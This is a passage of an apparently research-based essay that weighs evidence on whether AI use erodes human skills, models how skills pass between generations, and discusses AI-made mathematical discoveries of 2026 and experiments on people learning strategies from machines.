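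Credit is another possible incentive. Stack Overflow users earn reputation when others find their answers useful, but not when readers get those answers from an AI tool. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers. Links to sources in AI answers would help the second group and bring some readers back to the people who wrote the original answers. Because Stack Overflow ran the survey, respondents probably use the site more than most programmers.

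Having AI record solutions may be the easiest way to preserve this shared knowledge. KIberblick advises teams to write down any solution that took an AI agent more than five minutes, because otherwise five colleagues will ask the same question and get five slightly different answers. Stack Overflow has launched a test version of a service where agents share solutions and check one another's. If such a service works, a fix could help strangers even when the programmer who wanted it learned nothing. But agents often work on a company's private code, so somebody still has to separate the general lesson from the confidential details and agree to publish it.

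## What happens to human skills

Even if AI agents record their own fixes, some people still need to keep the skills to notice when a fix is wrong and to cope if the agents stop working.

### Three meanings of deskilling

People use the word "deskilling" for three different things. A surgeon who has operated by hand for twenty years may get worse at it after switching to a robot. A trainee who works only with the robot may never learn to operate by hand. And a surgeon may decide that operating by hand is no longer worth practising.

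A surgeon who has lost a skill can usually regain much of it with practice and can still teach some of it, but a trainee who never learned the skill has nothing to regain. Whether culture keeps accumulating therefore depends mostly on what beginners learn. In Enquist and colleagues' model, a rare skill dies out unless each person who has it passes it on to more than one learner, and a beginner who leaves the work to AI is no longer a learner in this sense.

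This kind of loss can stay hidden for decades. Suppose 4,000 people practise a craft for 40 years each, with 100 retiring and 100 starting every year. Then AI takes over the beginners' work and nobody new learns the craft. After 20 years, 2,000 practitioners are left, all in the second half of their careers. The average practitioner is more experienced than before, so a survey of their skills would look reassuring, but after another 20 years nobody is left to teach the craft.

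Losing a skill does little harm if nobody needs it or if people can relearn it from a book. It does more harm if the skill is tacit, meaning that people can show it but can't fully put it into words. It also does more harm if few experts remain, because by Henrich's formula a small group of learners loses its hardest skills even if everyone teaches as well as before. People who can't program or read a scan will also find it hard to notice a machine's mistakes, let alone improve the machine.

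### Learning with a machine that can do the work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of AI in schools. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023 (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

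KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on a test they took without it. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI. The hints prevented the harm but did not improve what students could do alone. Students may not notice this, as Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

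*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) looked for the same effect outside an experiment, using ten years of data from the online mathematics platform ALEKS. The publisher McGraw Hill runs ALEKS and employs four of the five researchers. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems on ALEKS are much harder to give to a chatbot, because students have to read a plot and move things on the screen.

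After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and didn't change measurably among fifth-graders. In placement tests, students answered word problems faster than before only when nobody supervised them.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at 6,698 randomly assigned questions from supervised placement tests. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students would have answered a question correctly before, about 64% would now. The estimate is rough, and the true fall in the odds could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

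The odds rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, which Rismanchian and colleagues take as evidence that AI explains both changes. The rise is good evidence that students used AI in those tests. But the same pattern would appear if students had become worse at word problems for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, and used AI when unsupervised. The fall in study time still makes AI the most likely cause of the decline.

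In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial run through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested adults learning something for work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library, and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, which is probably why they did better on these questions.

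Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
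| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups were very small, and people chose their own methods, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. Still, the programmers who had AI write everything finished only two and a half minutes faster than those who asked about concepts, and scored much lower. Nobody tested them again later, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap lasts. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of skill from AI agents, because people who use agents don't have to think through detailed questions.

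Easier access to AI help also seems to increase the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people in a logic-puzzle experiment asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone.

### When AI improved learning

Other trials found lasting gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let about half use AI. On a test right afterwards, which everyone took without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

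Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to see how students had used AI. Most had it explain things, and they kept their advantage. Those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the first day but not a week later. That comparison is weak because only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, relied on it mainly for writing.

Both groups in this trial spent the same amount of time on the task, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, told programmers to finish as fast as they could, and the ALEKS students could stop whenever they had an answer. A student who studies for 27% less time has to learn 37% more per minute to learn the same amount. AI could therefore teach more per minute than a textbook and still leave people knowing less, because they stop sooner.

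Law students also did better than expected in a trial that four University of Minnesota law professors ran with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. The professors had predicted that students who used AI to draw together the legal sources would later understand them less well. But these students did better on the next task, where nobody had AI, according to the abstract quoted by Centennial Man (2026). When everyone then used AI to revise their memos, the weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, says the students did better without AI on the second task because using it earlier had helped them understand the rules better.

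For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults solve a business problem with or without AI, then answer questions without it. They report that having used AI did not harm people's answers, and that it slightly helped those with less education. But the questions came immediately afterwards and were about the same problem, so they tested understanding of that problem more than general skill.

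Few researchers have followed learners for longer than a week or two. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) tracked undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-guided practice problems. They randomly assigned the students to one of two kinds of scheduled recall practice or to studying with AI as they liked, and concluded that whether the learning lasted depended on how the later practice was organised.

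The Signal, a newsletter, reports that in the longest workplace trial, which lasted three months, the economist David Autor and colleagues gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. On a later task without AI, the lawyers who had been given it did better than the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Senior lawyers gained most, while junior lawyers had more good results but also more poor ones. The researchers suggest that people may need basic expertise to gain lasting skill from AI's help. If so, AI could widen the gap between experts and beginners even if it raises average skill.

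*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly less. Signs one standard deviation stronger were associated with a gain about 18 rating points smaller, which is 6% of the average gain.

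Yao found no clear effect among users who had reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise their finals in person. Among university contestants who had started in the AI era, teams whose members' practice shifted further towards these traces scored somewhat higher. Yao attributes this to the contests' AI-free qualifying rounds, which let in people who use AI to practise and keep out those who use it instead of practising. The contests may also give people a reason to practise properly, but these data can't separate the two explanations.

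None of these researchers tested whether repeated use of AI gradually makes people worse at learning, as Collins and colleagues assumed in one of their simulations.

### Experts who had the skill already

The best-known evidence that experts get worse after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The doctors used it on some dates and not on others, so they kept doing some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% of the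 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

These doctors had about 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have lost much of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the system made them less motivated and less focused when it was off. Less focused doctors would be bad for patients, but attention is probably easier to restore than a lost skill.

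It's also possible that AI had little to do with the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres filled the gap from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies as in the earlier period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before AI arrived. If they had only become careless when the system was off, the rate with AI should have been at least as high as before, so something else may have lowered detection on all days. The drop in detection without AI did remain after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

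In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a later study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that long-term use of AI systems doesn't deskill doctors.

Evidence from other jobs is mixed as well. Yao cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying attention and stopped improving. But when an AI assistant in a call centre broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they got it.

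### Beginners without beginners' work

Experts usually pass on tacit skills by working beside beginners, who do routine work in return. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when AI takes over some of that work.

People in the model are novices for one period and experts for the next. A novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. In Ide's main example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the best 59% of experts can hire. The next generation learns only from these experts, so skill rises.

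Now suppose AI does more of the routine work and each expert needs only 1.2 novices. All novices still have jobs, but the best 83% of experts now hire, so some novices learn from worse experts than before. In the long run, output grows each generation by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the very best experts stand above the rest. With Ide's value of 0.5, growth falls from about 30% to 10% per generation. The table compares output with and without the new AI, using Ide's formula and an example in which machines are twice as productive as novices.

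| Generations since the new AI arrived | Output compared with no new AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | about equal |
| 4 | 16% lower |

The discount rate in the example suggests that a generation lasts about ten years, so people would be better off for about thirty years before falling behind.

Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because lenders can't seize a skill if the borrower doesn't repay. They can offer only their work in return for training. AI makes that work less valuable, so top experts automate it without considering that the novices they no longer train would have trained others.

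AI might also have the opposite effect by saving top experts so much time that they run more projects and take on more novices in total. Automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm, and a technology that creates new work for novices speeds up growth. Ide's main model leaves out both invention and novices learning from the AI. Without invention, growth in the model depends on there always being someone far better than everyone else to learn from.

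Ide cites evidence that junior work is shrinking. One team found that companies adopting generative AI cut junior employment 9% relative to other companies, while senior employment stayed the same. Another found that employment of early-career workers fell 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. However, other researchers found gains for younger workers, and AI had little measurable effect on earnings in Denmark.

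Even if the 16% figure is right and permanent, it would eventually mean about 16% fewer experts, not the loss of a profession. Ide's argument depends more on whom the remaining beginners learn from, which hardly anyone has measured. Ide cites some evidence that this matters, from a study of a large American company where young software engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

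Beginners may also keep their jobs but do different work. Cline (2026) argues in *Who learns to think like a lawyer* that junior lawyers who review AI drafts need the judgement they used to develop by writing drafts themselves. Experienced lawyers notice a missing precedent partly because they once made the same mistake. This fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who used AI were weakest at finding errors, and it may explain why some of the junior patent lawyers did badly.

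Trainee surgeons had a similar problem earlier. In robotic surgery, according to research summarised by Yao, the expert controls the operation from a console and no longer needs much help from the trainee. The usual ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found new ones.

### Calculators, writing and satellite navigation

People have handed skills over to tools many times, usually without lasting harm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. The king was probably right that people would memorise less. But reading doesn't require a trained memory, and writing let people follow arguments and calculations too long to hold in their heads.

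Calculators took over long division, and most adults are now slow at it. The loss has mattered little because calculators almost never make mistakes and children usually learn what division means before they rely on calculators. Shen and Tamkin give a similar example from accounting, where software took over the sums and accountants moved on to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Ide points out that spreadsheets automated clerks' arithmetic but created new work for junior analysts, such as checking complicated formulas.

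Satellite navigation is less clearly a success. Drivers who always follow directions may never learn a city's layout, and they don't usually learn more advanced navigation skills instead. For most people, rarely getting lost makes up for this. Ships' officers still learn to find their position without satellites, because losing the signal at sea can be fatal.

In Mesoudi's model, each step that people no longer have to learn leaves them more time to learn later ones. This helps only if they can learn the later steps without the earlier one. People can learn to read without memorising poems, but they may need to write simple programs before they can understand complicated ones. It also helps if the tool that takes over a step rarely makes mistakes or makes ones that are easy to notice, and if people have a reason to keep practising the skills they still need.

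Chess players have a reason to keep up their own skills, because they can't use computers in tournaments. Yao cites research that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Go professionals also learned from AlphaGo. Chess computers replaced the opponent, so players still had to think for themselves, whereas a chatbot can do the thinking for its user.

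AI also covers far more skills than any earlier tool. A calculator's user still has to decide which sum to do, but a chatbot can often decide that too. Someone who moves from writing code to checking it may find within a year or two that AI checks it better, which makes it much harder to know which higher skill to learn. If AI becomes better at every step, the loss of human skill might not slow the growth of knowledge at all. People would then need their skills mainly to understand and control what the machines do, and to manage without them if necessary.

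### How to tell which case AI is

The data that companies and governments collect are badly suited to measuring how AI affects human skills. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of AI use reveal much more about how people apply the skills they already have than about whether beginners are acquiring new ones. Experiments can measure learning, but not across the huge number of people who now use AI.

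The most useful evidence would come from following beginners for several years and testing them without AI, both on the skill AI took over and on the harder one they were supposed to move on to. For example, researchers could plant errors in AI-written legal drafts and compare how many are found by fifth-year lawyers who spent their first years writing drafts and by those who spent them reviewing drafts.

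Law firms could test how AI affects skills by comparing beginners who review AI drafts with beginners who write their own. If AI is like accounting software, the reviewers will become worse at writing drafts but find at least as many errors. If they do worse at both, AI has left a gap in their skills. Firms would have to start the comparison soon, while they still have beginners who write their own drafts.

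## Recombination, discovery and learning from machines

The loss of human skills would matter most if AI could only pass on what people already know, because people would still have to make every discovery and fewer of them would have learned how.

### The argument that AI only passes things on

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, call language models "imitation engines". They group them with writing, print and libraries, which give people better access to existing knowledge but don't produce new knowledge. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* adds markets, because a price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, much as a model condenses what millions of people have written. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, two of its four authors, restated the view in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*.

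A strict version of the argument has three premises:

1. A model learns only from what people have made.
2. It can reproduce this material and blend it, but it can't go beyond it.
3. Blending known things adds nothing new.

Together they imply that all innovation has to come from people, but the researchers' own claims are more careful. Yiu and colleagues accept that blending produces some novelty, as when many editors write a Wikipedia article that none of them could have written alone. They also exclude from their argument AI systems that learn by acting and observing the results. They claim that text and images alone may not be enough for the kind of innovation a small child is capable of, because that requires contact with the world.

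### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu and colleagues tested whether models can go beyond their training material. They gave 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models problems such as how to draw a circle without a compass, given a choice of a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. People usually associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot does the job. As a test of imitation, the researchers also asked which object goes best with the usual tool. Here the right answer is the ruler.

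| | Picked what goes with the tool | Picked what can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 60% | 9% |

Random guessing among three objects would be right a third of the time, so GPT-3's 9% means that it strongly favored the wrong object, as one would expect of a system that relies on which words occur together. But GPT-4, released only months after that version of GPT-3, scored 76%. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) points out that GPT-4 trailed the children by 9.3 percentage points, less than the 10.5 points by which the children trailed the adults, a gap that nobody takes as evidence that children can't innovate.

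A second test, which is harder to pass by association, uses a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on it. Some versions need one block and others need two. Four-year-olds who played with the box worked out how it behaved and used the right blocks to start it. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's observations in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to work out the rule.

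These results are three years old, a long time for language models, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Repeating the tests wouldn't help much, because they are now in the training data. Some of the models Yiu and colleagues tested already cited the researchers' own articles on blickets.

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) rejects the second premise on theoretical grounds. It argues that a model has to learn which differences in a text affect what comes next, and that this gives it general relationships, including causal ones, that it can apply to new sequences of words. These relationships describe the world only if the training text does. This seems a reasonable account of how a model could infer the blicket rule from written observations. The children also decided what to put on the box next, which this account doesn't cover.

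### Most inventions are combinations

The third premise, that blending adds nothing new, doesn't fit the history of human invention. Muthukrishna and Henrich name three main sources of innovation: lucky accidents, small improvements and recombination (joining existing ideas or parts). Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. He recognised what had happened because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems.

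If a discovery recombines ideas already in circulation, anyone who meets all of them can make it, which would explain why several people so often make the same discovery at about the same time. Darwin and Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population and Robert Chambers on the history of life, and travelling among islands with different animals. Researchers have also drawn family trees of bicycles and portable radios, which show later designs combining parts from different earlier ones.

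Muthukrishna and Henrich admit that most of this evidence consists of well-chosen examples. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* also calls the evidence for recombination scarce, though it cites two laboratory experiments and a study of American patents that support the idea. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* states that large leaps rarely come from reasoning about causes. If so, people make most of their big discoveries without the causal insight that Yiu and colleagues say language models lack.

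Winters (2020), in *Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?*, simulated how much recombination adds to small improvements. Problems and solutions are strings of the letters A and B. A solution works better if it takes fewer single-letter changes to turn it into the problem, so ABAB suits the problem ABAA better than BBBA does. Each of 100 simulated people can store four solutions and improve them by changing one letter or joining two solutions end to end. After ten steps they move on to a longer problem, which represents a harder one. Then a new generation inherits their problems and solutions, but some or all of its members may lose the solutions.

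| | Everyone inherits | Half lose their solutions | Everyone loses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes only | Slow growth that tails off | Growth stalls | Growth stalls |
| Joining only | No growth | Fast growth in bursts | Growth up to a ceiling |
| Both | Slow growth that tails off | Fastest growth, in bursts | Growth up to a ceiling |

In Winters' simulation, people who could combine solutions reached far harder problems, but only if some of them had lost what their parents knew. Winters argues that inherited solutions keep people on the path they are already on. This conflicts with Lewis and Laland's finding that preserving traits matters more than any kind of creativity, and it would count against a technology that preserves everything. But Winters shows only one run for each setting. The simulated people can also hold only four solutions and can't take them apart, while a language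 model has far more pieces to work with.

### Guessing what will work

Combining things is easy, but most combinations are useless. Someone who can use up to three materials at a time has 285 possible combinations with ten materials and 176,850 with 100. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (Yaman, Tian and Lindström, 2025) examines how people find the few that work.

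In one experiment, 1,243 people played a game of combining materials into tools, either alone or in groups of six whose members could see each other's discoveries. Some players saw pictures of real things, such as a stone and a log, while others played by the same rules with abstract symbols. Groups that saw pictures made about 1.7 times as many different items, according to the study's statistical model. Without the pictures, people did no better than a program that combined items at random, although they could still reason, remember and learn from one another.

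Players who saw pictures also preferred to combine things with different meanings. This was a good strategy because useful combinations often join things with different functions, such as the blade and handle of an axe.

Yaman and colleagues then simulated people who learn from each successful combination which things play similar roles. If red paint works on a log, they expect blue paint to work too. Populations that had this ability and could copy the best player made about twice as many different items as populations that could only copy, because they also learned from each copied recipe what kind of thing to try next.

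Language models have a lot of this kind of knowledge. Yaman and colleagues compared the simulated people's sense of which items are alike with that of a language model trained on ordinary text, and the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65. So a model trained only on what people wrote can already make good guesses about what to try, but an inventor also needs to try them.

People who share a sense of which combinations are plausible will also ignore the same implausible ones, which is a drawback of good guesses. This may partly explain why AI users' ideas resemble one another.

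### When a machine can check the answer

If a computer can score the results, a system can test its own guesses, and the first premise fails as well. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, has a language model propose changes to a program, runs each version, and keeps the ones with the best scores. The proposals draw on human text, but the scores come from running the programs.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. AlphaEvolve did better when they added encouragement such as "You can do this", and they don't know why. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of the results in a few months. The system's main advantage at that stage was that it could take on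 dozens of problems from several areas of mathematics.

Mathematics suits this method because a computer can also check whole proofs. A mathematician or an AI can write an argument in the programming language Lean precisely enough for a program to verify every step. A model can then attempt a proof thousands of times without a human having to read the failures.

### Four discoveries of 2026

AI systems settled several famous mathematical questions in 2026, and none of the answers was in anybody's writing beforehand.

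A row of 100 points one centimetre apart contains 99 pairs at that distance, and a ten-by-ten grid with the same spacing contains 180. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

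By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture said that if a polynomial formula moves the points of a space and stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. One formula that stretches evenly but sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute this, since nothing can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The search must therefore have had good guidance about where to look, the same advantage that players with pictures had over players with symbols.

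On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, with versions in Lean. The theorem is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table of 20 rows and columns, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and the proofs confirm it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

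Two companies published on the same day, a little like Darwin and Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently. By Muthukrishna and Henrich's reasoning, this suggests that much of what the proofs needed was already in the published literature, where both systems could learn it. This evidence is weak, because one company's announcement may have prompted the other's.

The best-known of these results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any number, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a tight limit on its error. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent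 mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs.

This proof draws on known ideas and a good deal of human direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it to one where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. Alpöge says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. An earlier partial result had drawn on decades of other people's work. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a certain function, and mathematicians had proved that it holds for at least 41.6% of them. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%.

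So these systems do combine what people have already worked out, but the results are still new. Using known ideas can't be what separates transmission from discovery, because human mathematicians use them too. It is often hard for outsiders to establish where a system got the ideas it used. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, rumours about the proof's origins had spread among mathematicians before the announcement, and OpenAI denied all the allegations.

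### When nobody has set the question

In each of these cases, people had asked the question decades earlier and agreed on what would count as an answer. Much of culture develops without a set question or an agreed test. In 1850, for example, nobody had asked for the telephone, and there was no score a computer could have used to search for it.

Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, simulate societies whose goals can change along with their techniques. One string of digits stands for everything a society can do, and another for its needs, problems and goals. The better the two match, and the more complex they are, the more resources the society gets. A car, for instance, is worth much less on a small island without roads or fuel, where nobody needs to travel far. The society spends its resources on changing either string, and complex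 techniques also take more resources to maintain.

In most runs the society used up its resources and stopped changing. Unlimited growth was rare and occurred only when goals and techniques developed together and chance and selection were balanced. Random changes had to keep disturbing the match between goals and techniques, while selection kept that match good enough to provide the resources for the next change.

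The goals in the simulation could come from people or from an AI, but systems like AlphaEvolve only improve techniques for goals that people have given them. If AI makes known problems much easier to solve while new problems arrive as slowly as before, progress could surge and then slow. Scientists may even find fewer new questions if AI draws them towards topics that already have plenty of data.

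It's harder to tell whether AI is good at finding questions, because it may take years to see whether a question was a good one. The evidence from 2026 of AI's abilities is very strong for problems with checkable answers and thin for the rest, partly because checkable achievements are the ones that get noticed.

### An experiment on learning from machines

A machine's discovery adds to human culture only if people adopt it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would adopt such a discovery and whether it would last after the machine was gone.

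Participants played a game on a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. Each link carried a reward of between −50 and 400 points, and players had ten moves to collect as much as they could. They could see only the links leading out of the node they were on. Players who avoided losses could find a steady supply of 200-point links, for a total of at most 2,000. Reaching the 400-point links meant first taking three losses of 50, but could bring the total to 2,650. Every network was different, so players had to learn the general strategy rather than memorise a route.

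The 1,155 participants formed 30 populations of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by trial and error, without human examples. The machines played 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people had time to play six networks.

Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves on four networks, copied them and then tried the same networks on their own. Afterwards they solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions.

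In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, in the fourth generation, and four people in the fifth generation learned it from that person. People's odds of taking a path with three losses were about 70% lower than if they had moved at random, so their sense of what was sensible kept them away from the best strategy.

In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine, and at least one person in each of the 15 populations picked up the strategy. Nine populations still had it in the last generation, four generations after the machines. By then, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. People in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than the others in the second generation and about 229 points more in the last. In each generation, between 30% and 50% of them explained in writing that they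 accepted losses on purpose, while almost nobody in the other populations did.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the strategy as permanently preserved in those nine populations, but "permanently" is a strong word for four generations. All 15 populations had the strategy after the first handover, and nine still had it after three more. If the risk was the same each time, each handover lost the strategy in about one in six of the populations that still had it. At that rate, about half of the nine would lose it within another four generations. The rate might well fall, though, because a strategy that many people in a group know is harder to lose.

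The experiment also paid people partly according to how well their learners did. Real discoverers and teachers often get no such reward, which is why the free-rider problem arises in the copying models.

### What makes a discovery teachable

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery can change human culture if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it and pass it on, and can see that it works better.

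The pilot experiments failed, either because the strategy was so simple that people found it without help or because it required such a long and exact sequence of moves that they couldn't learn it. The final version used a strategy that takes one sentence to explain but that people seldom think of. The experiment is good evidence that such discoveries can last, but because the strategy was chosen deliberately, it isn't evidence of how common they are.

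To see what happens when a condition fails, the researchers simulated 20 generations of 20 agents, with five machines in the first generation. Each human agent made ten tries, and only 1% of these went towards the better strategy. Ten human agents together therefore averaged one such try, while a machine with 1,000 tries and no preference between the strategies averaged 500. With machines like this, human agents in the last generation often used strategies that they would almost never have found themselves. If the strategy was hard to copy, it didn't spread. It also spread poorly if learners paid little attention to who was doing better, or if luck affected the scores so much that they couldn't tell.

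Go meets all three conditions. AlphaGo played moves that people hardly ever considered, players could study and imitate them, and it is easy to see who won. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research by Shin and others, which found that people's decisions in Go improved after such programs appeared and linked the improvement to more novel moves. But Go players can still train with the programs every day, so Go shows that people can learn from machines, not that they would keep what they learned without them.

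Chess is an example of how discoveries can be made easier to learn. Schut and others extracted strategic concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and grandmasters could apply some after seeing only a few examples. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest choosing such concepts by first testing whether one AI can teach them to another. That seems an easy way to avoid spending grandmasters' time on ideas that nobody can learn.

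AlphaFold, by contrast, meets the conditions of being hard to find and visibly better, but so far it has given people no new intuition about how proteins fold. Brinkmann and colleagues class it as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve. That description fits AlphaFold's skill at predicting shapes much better than it fits the predicted shapes themselves. If every copy of AlphaFold vanished, biologists would still have those shapes, but they would be no better at predicting new ones than they were before.

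### Digesting a proof

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 vary widely in how easily people can understand them. The Jacobian counterexample is short enough for a mathematician to check in one sitting, but checking it doesn't explain why it exists. A "digestion" like Tao's is meant to explain that. In a digestion, a mathematician reworks a result until other people can see the idea behind it. Two mathematicians at Anthropic did something similar for Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, in a concise note for experts.

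Nobody has yet done this for the full proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 20 pages a day, it would take 34 years to read.

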